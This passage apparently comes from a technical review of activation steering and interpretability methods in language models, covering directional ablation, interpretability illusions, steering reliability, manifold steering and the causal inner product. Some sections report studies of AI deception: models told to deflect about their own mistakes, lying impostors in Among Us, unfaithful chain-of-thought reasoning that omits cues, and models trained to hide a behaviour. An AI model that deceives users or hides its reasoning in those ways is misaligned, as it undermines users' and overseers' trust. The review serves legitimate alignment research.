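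In a multiple-choice test on Qwen2-7B, where scoring is exact, the detector also did worse on the model's own answers (AUROC 0.688) than on answers supplied to it (0.957). A direction found while a model reads supplied text may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when it generates text.

### Do interventions push activations out of range?

Later layers learned to process the activations that ordinary text produces. Adding a large vector can create an activation that no text would produce, so the model's response may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

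Models can sometimes detect such changes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* added vectors for 500 concepts to Gemma 3 27B's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. For 242 of the concepts, the model reported one in at least 32% of trials, and it never reported one when no vector was added. A steered model may therefore be reacting partly to the disturbance itself. Removing a direction can also have unexpected effects. In a test with weaker vectors, ablating the model's refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

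Adding random vectors of the same length helps test whether steering changes behaviour only because it pushes activations out of their normal range. Random vectors push activations out of range too, so if they leave the behaviour unchanged, being out of range can't be the whole explanation. Steering with small strengths also helps, because it moves activations less. Interchange interventions reduce the problem further because they use only readings that the model has produced itself, but they can still combine a reading from one input with the rest of an activation from another, even if the two never occur together.

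Guerner and colleagues create unusual combinations on purpose to break correlations, so an unusual combination isn't necessarily a flaw. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless changes, which have no effect on behaviour, from changes that activate pathways the model does not normally use. Only the second kind would make an experiment misleading.

### Can backup mechanisms hide necessity?

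Ablation can also miss a real cause, because removing a direction may change little even if the model normally uses it. McGrath and colleagues found that when researchers disable one component of a model, others that are normally inactive can perform its function (cited in Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*). The model may also represent the same concept in more than one place.

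Researchers can remove the direction at every layer and token position, which prevents later layers from writing it back. They can also look for components that become more active after the ablation and disable those too. But the model might still have the same information in another direction, so a null result always leaves some doubt. A result where the behaviour disappears is more secure, because backup mechanisms would only weaken the ablation's effect.

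### Can a swap switch on a dormant pathway?

Makelov and colleagues pointed out that a swap can produce the predicted output through a pathway that the model never uses. They illustrate this with a tiny network that turns a number x into three hidden entries, (x, 0, x), and then outputs twice the second entry plus the third. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third entry, because the first isn't connected to the output and the second is always zero.

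Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden entries are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) changes the base entries to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing the third entry with its source value would give the same output, but this swap leaves the third entry unchanged. The direction combines the first entry, which differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output, with the second, which affects the output but never differs. The swap therefore uses the difference in the first entry to change the second, and this changes the output.

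Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 with the same two-name task. They trained one direction in the residual stream and another in the hidden activations of an MLP layer that earlier work had found to be unimportant for the task. They then removed the part of each direction that the next weights map to zero, and swapped activations along what was left. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means no preference on average, and how often it flipped the answer.

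| What the swap replaced | Fall in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the ignored part, and copying the whole layer did not move the answer towards the wrong name. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, and further experiments supported its role in the model's computation. They conclude that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion, which is reassuring for work on concept directions.

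Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that ordinary activations vary in ways that later weights ignore, so a good direction will usually have an ignored part too. Their example is the third entry of the tiny network, the direction (0, 0, 1), which everyone accepts. Removing its ignored part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction would fail the test. But it fails only because the vector was not rescaled to length 1, the length Makelov and colleagues use in their swap. With rescaling, the output is 5 again.

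Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. GPT-2 gets the name right 91.6% of the time, so they interpret a swap that flips 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a model often contribute to the same answer, so a part matters if swapping it consistently removes half of the model's preference for the correct name, even if that swap alone rarely flips the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, because each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts.

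The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation. Both sides accept that a trained direction can work through a combination of activations that ordinary inputs do not produce. Atticus Geiger, one of the authors of the reply, is also an author of the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

Comparing each direction's effect with that of patching the whole state helps identify misleading directions, but not reliably. It shows that the MLP direction is misleading, since copying the whole layer had almost no effect. It also casts doubt on the residual-stream direction, which had a larger effect than copying the whole stream, although other evidence supports that direction. It does not detect the misleading direction in the tiny network, whose effect exactly equals that of copying everything. A mean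 difference is less likely to be misleading, because it is zero in every entry whose average is the same for both groups of inputs.

### What each result means

| Test | Question | Positive result | Null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | Is a change along the direction enough to cause the behaviour? | It is enough in the contexts tested, but the model may normally produce the behaviour in another way. | Weak evidence. The layer, strength or vector may be wrong. |
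| Directional ablation | Does the behaviour need the direction? | It needs the direction or something removed with it. | It does not need the direction, or a backup replaced it. |
| RLACE or LEACE, then a new linear probe | Is the linear information gone? | The erasure worked. The model's behaviour is still untested. | The erasure was incomplete. |
| RLACE or LEACE while the model runs | Does the behaviour need the linear information at that layer? | It needs that information or something erased with it. | It does not need the information there, uses a nonlinear form of it, or has a backup. |
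| Interchange along a fixed direction | Do the model's own differences along the direction affect the output? | They carry at least part of the effect, unless the swap activated a dormant pathway. | They have little effect at that layer, or other copies of the information outweigh them. |
| Distributed alignment search | Can training find a direction or subspace whose swap gives the predicted output? | It can. Held-out inputs and whole-state patching help to show whether the model uses it. | No linear subspace of that size works there, or the training failed to find it. |

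## Does a direction mean the same thing at every strength and in every context?

A direction's effect can change with its strength and with the input. Some vectors steer a model towards a different task at each length, and others have the opposite of the intended effect on a third of inputs. Researchers seldom test the two assumptions steering relies on, which are that a longer push along a direction gives more of the same concept and that the push has the same effect on every input.

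### One vector, four tasks

In November 2026, Hewitt trained a single vector v to steer a language model for four different tasks when scaled by four different numbers, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v steers for the first task alone, adding α₂v steers for the second alone, and so on. This vector's length therefore determines which behaviour the model shows, rather than how strongly it shows a single behaviour.

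Hewitt trained the vector by gradient descent to make chosen replies more probable, with a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and a penalty of this kind usually keeps the steered model's predictions close to the original model's. For one vector and four lengths, such an objective has roughly this form:

maximise the sum over tasks i of [ log P(chosen reply for task i | prompt, h + αᵢv) − λ × KL penalty ]

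The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. The same v appears in all four terms, so training has to find one line through activation space along which the model's behaviour changes from task to task.

One of the four tasks was to produce text with negative sentiment. A typical prompt is a request for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, and the reply succeeds if a language model classifies it as negative. Hewitt had used positive sentiment in earlier work but switched because ordinary replies are already slightly positive.

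In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer the model toward their own task, but whose sum steers it toward an unrelated third task. If adding vectors combined their concepts, the sum should have produced both original behaviours.

Both results are possible because later layers are not linear. Suppose a later layer has neurons that output nothing until their input passes a threshold, and let t be the reading along v. Three such neurons can together compute

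max(0, t − 1) − 2 max(0, t − 2) + max(0, t − 3)

This is 0 at t = 1, rises to 1 at t = 2, and is 0 again from t = 3 onwards, so together these neurons respond only to a medium push. Three more with higher thresholds could respond only to a strong one. The effects of two pushes may also fail to add. A neuron that sums the readings along two orthogonal directions and has a threshold of 1.5 does not respond to a push of 1 along either direction alone, but does respond to both pushes at once. Large models have thousands of neurons in each layer, so training can produce many such combinations.

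### Are trained vectors unnatural?

A trained vector may not resemble anything the model computes on ordinary text, so its odd behaviour may be poor evidence of how the model represents its own concepts. This is less of a concern for mean differences and sparse-autoencoder features, which are derived from activations on real text.

Hewitt anticipates and rejects this objection. He sees no reason to call a mean difference more natural than a trained vector, because averages of activations in high-dimensional spaces are odd too, and it is unclear what should count as a basic feature. He adds that trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He thinks anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples, though he accepts that such a definition may exist.

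The point about performance is the least convincing of these. A trained vector may work well because training found a route that the model does not normally use. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that swaps along trained directions often changed the output more than copying the whole activation did. Hewitt's experiments prove that vectors of this kind exist in ordinary models, but they do not show how often a mean difference for honesty or trust would behave the same way. To find out, researchers would have to steer with mean-difference vectors at many strengths, both alone and added together. Hewitt does cite Hong and colleagues (2026) and van der Weij and colleagues (2024), who had trouble steering several concepts at once, although both groups also found ways to improve the results.

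Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but he objects to treating linearity as reliable enough to build safety work on. He argues that researchers should instead expect a model to process any intervention in a complicated way, and put their effort into strong evaluations. A test of a trust vector at one strength therefore supports a conclusion about that strength only.

### Why steering backfires on some inputs

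Even at a fixed strength, the same vector can shift a model's behavior in the intended direction on one input and in the opposite direction on another. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that this reversal occurred on many inputs, and that how well steering worked depended mainly on the dataset.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's personality and behaviour, in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other does not. For each set, they computed a mean-difference vector from 250 questions, added it to Llama 2 7B Chat on 500 other questions, and measured the change in the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. The average change was in the intended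 direction, but the gap moved the wrong way on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the set. A move the wrong way makes the intended answer less likely, though it does not always change the model's answer.

Two properties of the training activations predicted which sets would steer well. The first is how closely the paired differences align with their average. In the earlier example, the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) each have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with their average, (3, 0). The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an average in the same direction, (1, 0), but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with it, so a steering vector in that direction represents them poorly. The second property is how well the positive and negative examples separate along the mean-difference line, as measured by d′. The two groups formed tight clusters in the most steerable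 sets and overlapped in the least steerable.

In his thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun concludes that steering vectors fail when the model represents a behaviour in a nonlinear way that a straight line approximates poorly. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the set of questions mixes several concepts, which would give scattered differences even if the model represented each concept linearly.

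Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the search to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. They measured steerability as a slope, namely how much the gap between the two answers grows for each unit of steering strength. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

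SNR = (length of the mean difference)² / (total variance of positive examples + total variance of negative examples)

In the earlier text-length example, the mean difference was (1, 0) and both entries had variance 1 in each group, so the ratio is 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.25. This ratio counts the spread in every direction, while d′ counts only the spread along the line between the means.

| Predictor | Correlation with steerability, range over six models | After controlling for dataset | After controlling for layer | Rank correlation with recovery of the true direction (synthetic data) |
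|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Agreement of paired differences with their mean | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 | −0.42 |

Manifold capacity reflects how few random dimensions are needed to separate the two groups. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the paired differences occupy.

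Across all models and datasets, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which accounts for about 58% of the variation. Length could explain some of this correlation, because a longer mean difference raises the ratio and, unless researchers rescale their vectors, also steers the model harder at the same strength setting. But agreement between differences doesn't depend on length and predicted steerability nearly as well, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

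The last column of the table comes from artificial activations, which Bhattarai and Alhanai built from a known concept direction and randomly selected interfering ones. The ratio tended to be high when the mean difference was close to the true direction. It was only weakly related to the number of interfering directions (−0.33) and unrelated to the largest overlap between directions. This suggests that steering works when the examples recover the right direction. However, the artificial data had a true direction by design, so the experiment cannot show that a concept in a real model has one. Bhattarai and Alhanai also caution that their results are correlational and come from multiple-choice questions, and that they did not measure fluency.

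These statistics take very little computation, so a researcher can check a trust dataset before steering with it. But they describe the dataset as a whole, so the researcher can't use them to predict which inputs the vector will backfire on. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) proposes that a concept has a central axis and that the plane at right angles to it contains sensitive and insensitive sectors, which would explain why the same push along the axis can succeed for one input and fail for another.

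### Do vectors work in new settings?

When a vector fails in a new setting, either it no longer represents anything relevant there, or the model barely responds to any such vector in that setting. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between these explanations. Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and it is unfaithful if it leaves out something that affected the answer. The researchers gave three models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong option, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or an unethical insider tip. They counted the reasoning as faithful if it mentioned the cue. The main vectors were mean differences between replies that mentioned the cue and replies that did not.

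Steering worked reliably only on the largest model, Gemma 3 12B. The share of its replies that mentioned the professor rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU (general knowledge), 10 on BBH (reasoning) and 6 on GPQA (graduate-level science). Gemma 3 4B hardly changed on any of the three. Small net changes also combined larger increases and decreases. On GPQA, 22% of Gemma 3 12B's replies began to mention the professor and 16% stopped.

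Where a vector came from made little difference to its effect. When Nguyen and colleagues moved vectors between datasets, a vector's effect on the new dataset had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of the vector built for that dataset, and only 0.22 with its own effect on its original dataset. When they moved vectors between cues, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.11. The high correlations are partly inflated because both measurements used the same test questions. With separate questions, they fell to 0.75 between datasets and 0.41 between cues, although Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to noise in the smaller samples. On Qwen3.5 9B, vectors built from datasets where steering had no effect still raised mentions on GPQA, so a null result in one setting does not show that a vector will have no effect in another.

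The method used to construct the vector also mattered little. Four methods gave increases of 24 to 28 points on MMLU, even though one of them trained the vector towards a reply that named no particular cue. Strength made little difference either, since tripling it left Gemma 3 12B's average gain on GPQA at about 7 points. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a longer vector means more of the concept.

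The MMLU results suggest that steering mostly changed what the model reported, rather than making it pay more attention to the cue. Gemma 3 12B chose the cued option in 32% of cases without steering and 35% with it, but the share of those cases in which it did not mention the cue fell from 31% to 5%. Still, a reply can mention a cue that had no influence on the answer, so more mentions do not always mean more faithful reasoning.

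Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, had more success with honesty. They gave Llama 3.3 70B 50 scenarios in which it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. Each scenario had two versions of the instructions, which differed only in whether the last line instructed the model to report truthfully or to deflect. They then trained a linear probe on the resulting replies and took the direction from it.

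Two of the three steering methods do not change an activation if its reading is already above a threshold. With a threshold of 1, the target method moves every lower reading to one fixed value, such as 3, so readings of 0 and 0.8 both become 3. The mirror method reflects lower readings across the threshold, so 0 becomes 2 and 0.8 becomes 1.2. Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every reading, including those already above the threshold.

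Herbster and colleagues then used the same honesty direction in settings that had played no part in its extraction:

| Setting (Llama 3.3 70B) | No steering | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty score on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Crewmates' win rate in the game Among Us, with only the lying impostors steered | 49% | 95% | 80% |
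| Honesty score on MASK after fine-tuning on risky financial data | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

The direction was extracted from the model before the fine-tuning in the last row, but it still worked afterwards. It also helped an AI investigator question models that others had trained to hide a behaviour. The investigator uncovered the behaviour in roughly 80% to 90% of cases, compared with about 40% for an earlier honesty-steering tool.

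The mirror method's scores are better evidence than the target method's, although the target method's are the highest in the table. On Llama, honesty steering with the target method reduced general ability, because neutral text often had readings near or below the threshold and the method changed those too. An impostor can also lose by playing badly, so the 95% may reflect lost skill as well as honesty. The mirror method preserved ability best and still produced large gains in all three rows.

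The two projects differ in too many ways to tell what caused their different results. Herbster and colleagues used larger models, chose the layer by steering at every layer and comparing the results, and corrected only low readings. Nguyen and colleagues chose the layer with probes that had overfitted their training data. The projects also had different targets, and a model's general tendency to tell the truth may be easier to change than whether it mentions one detail. Herbster and colleagues credit their results to good training data and the choice of layer. In the faithfulness experiments, at least, changing how the vector was built had little effect.

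Across the four GPQA cues, Nguyen and colleagues also found no relationship between how well a probe detected mentions and how well steering worked. Four cues are too few to overturn the correlations that Bhattarai and Alhanai found, but those correlations came from choices between two fixed answers and may not extend to written reasoning.

### Many vectors for one concept

Hewitt showed that one direction can have several effects, but very different directions can also have the same effect. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which varied in whether they included the answer, an instruction or worked examples. The vectors steered about equally well, but their pairwise cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found the same with function vectors. A function vector captures a task that a model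 has picked up from examples in its prompt, and can make the model perform that task. Function vectors for the same concept were almost orthogonal when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple choice. The researchers also built what they call concept vectors from a different combination of attention outputs, and these were more stable across formats.

*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, ICML 2026) tested whether a steering vector for a concept encodes that concept. If it does, splitting the vector into sparse-autoencoder features should turn up the concept's feature more often than chance would. The test covered 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The matching feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Vectors computed directly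 from activations overlapped mainly with features for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed behaviour most, but were almost orthogonal to the features for their concepts.

Shukla takes this as evidence that changing a model's behaviour and matching its representation are different things. But the features may be a poor standard of comparison. Features chosen by their descriptions did poorly in the AxBench tests by Wu and colleagues, and *Steering LLMs?* warns that such descriptions may hold in only one dataset. If a feature labelled "trust" does not represent trust, a good trust vector need not contain it.

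There is also a mathematical reason to expect mismatches. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* shows that a model's inputs and outputs do not determine a unique steering vector at a given layer, because large families of vectors produce indistinguishable behaviour. For example, if later layers respond only to the first entry of an activation, adding (1, 0) has the same effect as adding (1, 2), although their cosine similarity is only 0.45. A low score on Shukla's test is therefore compatible with a vector that changes the right concept, but we cannot infer a vector's meaning from its effect alone.

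### Curves instead of straight lines

Some of these failures may occur because steering moves in a straight line while the model's activations lie on a curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using concepts whose order is known. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer. The seven averages form a loop in weekday order.

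Suppose the days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the activation is only 0.22 from the centre, where no day lies. Halfway along the arc, it is still on the circle, midway between Tuesday and Wednesday. Wurgaft and colleagues compare these two routes:

straight: h(t) = (1 − t) h₀ + t h₁
along the curve: h(t) = s((1 − t) u₀ + t u₁)

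Here h₀ and h₁ are the starting and final activations, u₀ and u₁ are their positions along the fitted curve, and t runs from 0 to 1. The function s converts a position on the curve into an activation. The method is called manifold steering because such a smooth curve, or a surface in more dimensions, is a manifold.

Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along each route and recorded the probability the model gave to each answer. Along the curve, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and at times unrelated words became more likely than any day. The researchers call this "teleportation".

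They also fitted a curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and measured how far each steered path deviated from it. The next table shows the results for four tasks and the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve.

| Task | Correlation, distances along the activation curve | Correlation, straight-line distances | Straying from normal outputs, curve | Straying from normal outputs, straight line |
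|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, straight-line steering strayed 2.8 times as far as steering along the curve. This comparison somewhat favours the curve, because both fitted curves pass through averages for the same answers. The researchers therefore also chose a smooth path through the outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the activation curve more closely than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42 for days of the week, and 0.47 compared with 0.24 for ages. Results were similar for a model trained to predict video of a car in a valley. Straight-line steering blurred the car and then made it jump, while steering along the curve moved it smoothly up the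 hill.

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that steering requires finding the right geometry, not the right direction. Their evidence is strongest for concepts with many ordered values. The straight line and the curve end at the same activation, so the curve's advantage lies in the intermediate steps. A dataset with only two groups, such as trusting and distrusting replies, has no intermediate examples for fitting a curve. To use the method for trust, researchers would need graded examples that run from suspicion through partial reliance to full acceptance, which, unlike the days of the week, have no ready-made order.

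The method also applies to two concepts at once. Wurgaft and colleagues gave a language model sequences of words generated by a random walk on a five-by-five grid, from which the model learned each word's position. They then fitted a curved surface to the activations. Moving along one coordinate of the surface changed the horizontal position but barely changed the vertical position, and vice versa. Straight-line steering again made the position jump. It may therefore be possible to control two concepts separately along a curved surface even if fixed straight directions for them interfere with each other.

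## What would show that two directions are separate?

Researchers can test directly whether two concepts are separable by steering each one and checking whether the other stays the same. They often rely on easier checks instead, such as measuring the angle between the two directions. But steering with one direction can change both concepts even when the directions are at right angles.

### Why a low cosine is weak evidence

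A cosine near 0 is weak evidence that two directions are separate, because almost any two directions in a large model have one. Suppose one unit vector is (1, 0, 0, …) and the other is chosen at random. Their cosine is the first entry of the random vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the cosine has a typical size of 1/√d. For d = 4,096 this is 1/64, or about 0.016, and about 95% of random pairs have a cosine within 0.03 of zero. A cosine of 0.02 between a trust vector and a compliance vector is therefore typical of two random vectors. A cosine of 0.1 is about six times the typical size and suggests a slight overlap.

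Two directions for the same concept can also be almost orthogonal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) describes two directions that detect whether a question is about something real or invented, one computed from Gemma 2 2B's activations and the other from the output vectors of words that tend to open cautious or confident answers. Each direction separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly, but their cosine similarity was only 0.11. If the researchers had named one direction "invented" and the other "uncertain", readers could have mistaken the low cosine for evidence that the model represents two concepts separately.

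The angle between two directions can also fail to predict their effects. In the experiments on whether a model's reasoning mentions a cue, Nguyen and colleagues found that one vector worked on other datasets even though it did not align with the vectors built from those datasets.

*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) points out that orthogonality also differs from statistical independence. In the earlier text-length example, both entries of the activation had variance 1 and their covariance was 0.8. Readings along the orthogonal directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) therefore have a correlation of 0.8, while readings along (1, 0) and (−0.8, 1) are uncorrelated even though the cosine between those directions is −0.62.

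Even if two directions are orthogonal and their readings are independent, a later layer can read one and write the other. Suppose a neuron responds to e₁ = (1, 0) and writes along e₂ = (0, 1):

h(after) = h(before) + max(0, e₁·h(before)) e₂

Without steering, the activation (1, 0) becomes (1, 1). If a researcher first adds 2e₁, the activation is (3, 0), which becomes (3, 3). Steering along e₁ has raised the reading along e₂ from 1 to 3, even though the two directions remain orthogonal.

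A low cosine between two directions may not show that their concepts are unrelated. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, trained simple models on simulated data with several yes-or-no concepts, some of which influenced others. With enough dimensions, the directions tended to be almost orthogonal whether or not the concepts influenced each other.

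Low overlap is still useful. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, propose training sparse autoencoders with a penalty on overlap between features. They derive an upper limit, dependent on this overlap, on how much interference between features can spread. The penalty addresses side effects from overlapping vectors, but a later layer can still use one concept to compute another, as the neuron in the example does.

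### When two concepts usually occur together

A high cosine can also be misleading. Suppose concept A adds e₁ = (1, 0) to the activation and concept B adds e₂ = (0, 1). Out of 1,000 examples, 450 have both concepts, 450 have neither, 50 have only A and 50 have only B, so B is present in 90% of the examples with A and 10% of those without it.

The average activation is (1, 0.9) with A and (0, 0.1) without it, so the mean difference for A is a = (1, 0.8). The same calculation for B gives b = (0.8, 1). Their cosine is 1.6 / 1.64 ≈ 0.98. A researcher could easily conclude that the model represents A and B as one concept, although their true directions are orthogonal.

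An obvious remedy is to project b out of a:

a − (a·b / b·b) b = (1, 0.8) − 0.976 × (0.8, 1) ≈ (0.22, −0.18)

The result is orthogonal to b, but it isn't e₁, and adding it reduces B. Before the projection, each unit of A came with 0.8 units of B. Now it comes with −0.8 units, so the side effect is the same size but has the opposite sign. This happens because b also contains A, so subtracting enough of b to make the vectors orthogonal removes most of A and more than all of B.

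A crossed design avoids the problem by using equal numbers of examples with both concepts, only A, only B and neither. B is then present in half of the examples with A and half of those without A, so the two groups' averages are (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5). Their difference is (1, 0), which is e₁. The same examples give e₂ for B. The table compares the three vectors for A after scaling each to length 1.

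| Vector for A | Change in A | Change in B | Cosine with b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Mean difference with b projected out | 0.78 | −0.62 | 0 |
| Mean difference from the crossed design | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |

The only vector that leaves B unchanged has a cosine of 0.62 with b, while the vector with a cosine of 0 lowers B substantially. Comparing cosines would have led the researcher to choose the wrong vector.

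The researcher can recover e₁ from the original 1,000 examples by comparing the 50 that have only A with the 450 that have neither. If A never occurred without B, no analysis of the data could separate them. With real activations, an average over 50 examples would be noisy, so it is better to write more examples of the rare combinations. For trust and compliance, these are replies that trust the user but refuse, and replies that doubt the user but help.

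Researchers can also use a crossed design to test whether A has the same direction when B is present as when it is absent, by computing the mean difference for A separately in each case and comparing the two. Jiang and colleagues describe how the two directions can differ when a model trains on only some kinds of context. A single vector for A would then average them and might fit neither case well.

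Some methods force directions to be orthogonal, so the angle between them is not evidence that they are separate. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) trains concept vectors while penalizing any overlap between them. It warns that too heavy a penalty would probably produce random orthogonal directions that no longer represent the concepts. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) splits each concept's direction into a part shared by all settings and an orthogonal part specific to each setting. It uses exact orthogonality as a simplification, without assuming that the true directions are exactly orthogonal. Its evidence is accuracy after the relationship between concept and setting shifts. In one such test, its main variants stayed above 99%, compared with 95.8% for the best single-direction method.

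### The causal inner product

The ordinary cosine has a more basic problem, which is that training does not determine it. After the last layer, a model turns the final activation λ into word probabilities by comparing it with an output vector γ for each word:

P(word y) is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y))

Park and colleagues point out that the probabilities depend only on these dot products, and that many different sets of vectors have the same dot products. For example, if λ is (2, 1) and two concepts have the output directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the dot products are 2 and 1. They stay the same if λ becomes (2, −1) and the output directions become (1, 0) and (1, 1), but the cosine between the two concept directions rises from 0 to 0.71. If every activation and every output vector is transformed in this way, the model's predictions do not change.

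Park and colleagues therefore look for an inner product, a generalised dot product, that gives 0 for concepts that can vary independently. They call such concepts causally separable. For example, a word's language and its gender are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French and male or female. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not, because a word can't become both. This definition concerns the concepts themselves, so a model might still be unable to change one without changing the other.

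To find a suitable inner product, they assume that the value of one concept in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary reveals almost nothing about the value of the other. Knowing that a random word is French, for instance, gives little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this they derive a family of inner products, and use the simplest:

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ y

Here x and y are concept directions built from differences between output vectors, and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. The formula is equivalent to whitening the vectors and then taking an ordinary dot product. Whitening rescales the space so that the output vectors vary equally in all directions. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing this member of the family over the others.

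Suppose the output vectors have two entries, each with variance 1, and the covariance between the entries is 0.8. The directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 1) are then orthogonal under the causal inner product, although their ordinary cosine is 0.62. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0, but their cosine under the causal inner product is −0.8.

Park and colleagues tested the formula on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. Most pairs had a causal inner product near 0, and the larger values were mainly between related concepts, such as different verb forms or different pairs of languages. They also used the inner product to build steering vectors. After the prompt "Long live the", the male-to-female vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but did not change the probability of "King" relative to "king".

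This effect is selective, but the setting is very favourable. The intervention changed the final activation, so no later layer could mix the concepts. The balance between "King" and "king" then depends directly on a dot product that the method is designed to bring close to 0.

A low causal inner product may also be an artefact of whitening. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated related experiments on categories of words and found that joy and sadness were almost orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories made of random objects were almost orthogonal too, and so were ordinary categories in a model with random, untrained output vectors. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make every word orthogonal to every other, so even invented categories would pass the test. Real models have fewer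 dimensions than words, but enough that most pairs of words are still nearly orthogonal after whitening.

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) take this into account in *When Language Representations Interact* by treating the exceptions to orthogonality as the evidence. They compared 28 pairs of languages in three models and found that the exceptions matched known relationships between languages, which whitening alone would not explain. A large causal inner product is therefore stronger evidence that two concepts are linked than a small one is that they are separate.

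Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether the covariance matrix contributes anything specific to language. They used it to transfer concept directions between languages, in 17 models and four language pairs. As a control, they built fake matrices with the same variances along random directions. The real matrix did better than a method without whitening in 50.3% of the 68 comparisons, and the fake one did so in 51.0%. The result doesn't refute the causal inner product, because transferring directions between languages is a different task from separating concepts. But it gives no sign that the matrix's particular directions have the meaning the theory requires.

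The formula also might not apply to directions from the middle of a model. Park and colleagues built their directions from output words and left intermediate layers to later research. Acharya and colleagues found that differences between output words lie mostly where the output vectors vary a lot, while concept directions computed from activations lie mostly where those vectors vary little. The inverse covariance gives the most weight to these low-variance directions, so small errors there could change the result a lot.

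Another difficulty is that no pairs of words differ only in trust in the user. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) makes the same point about truthfulness.

### Representational independence

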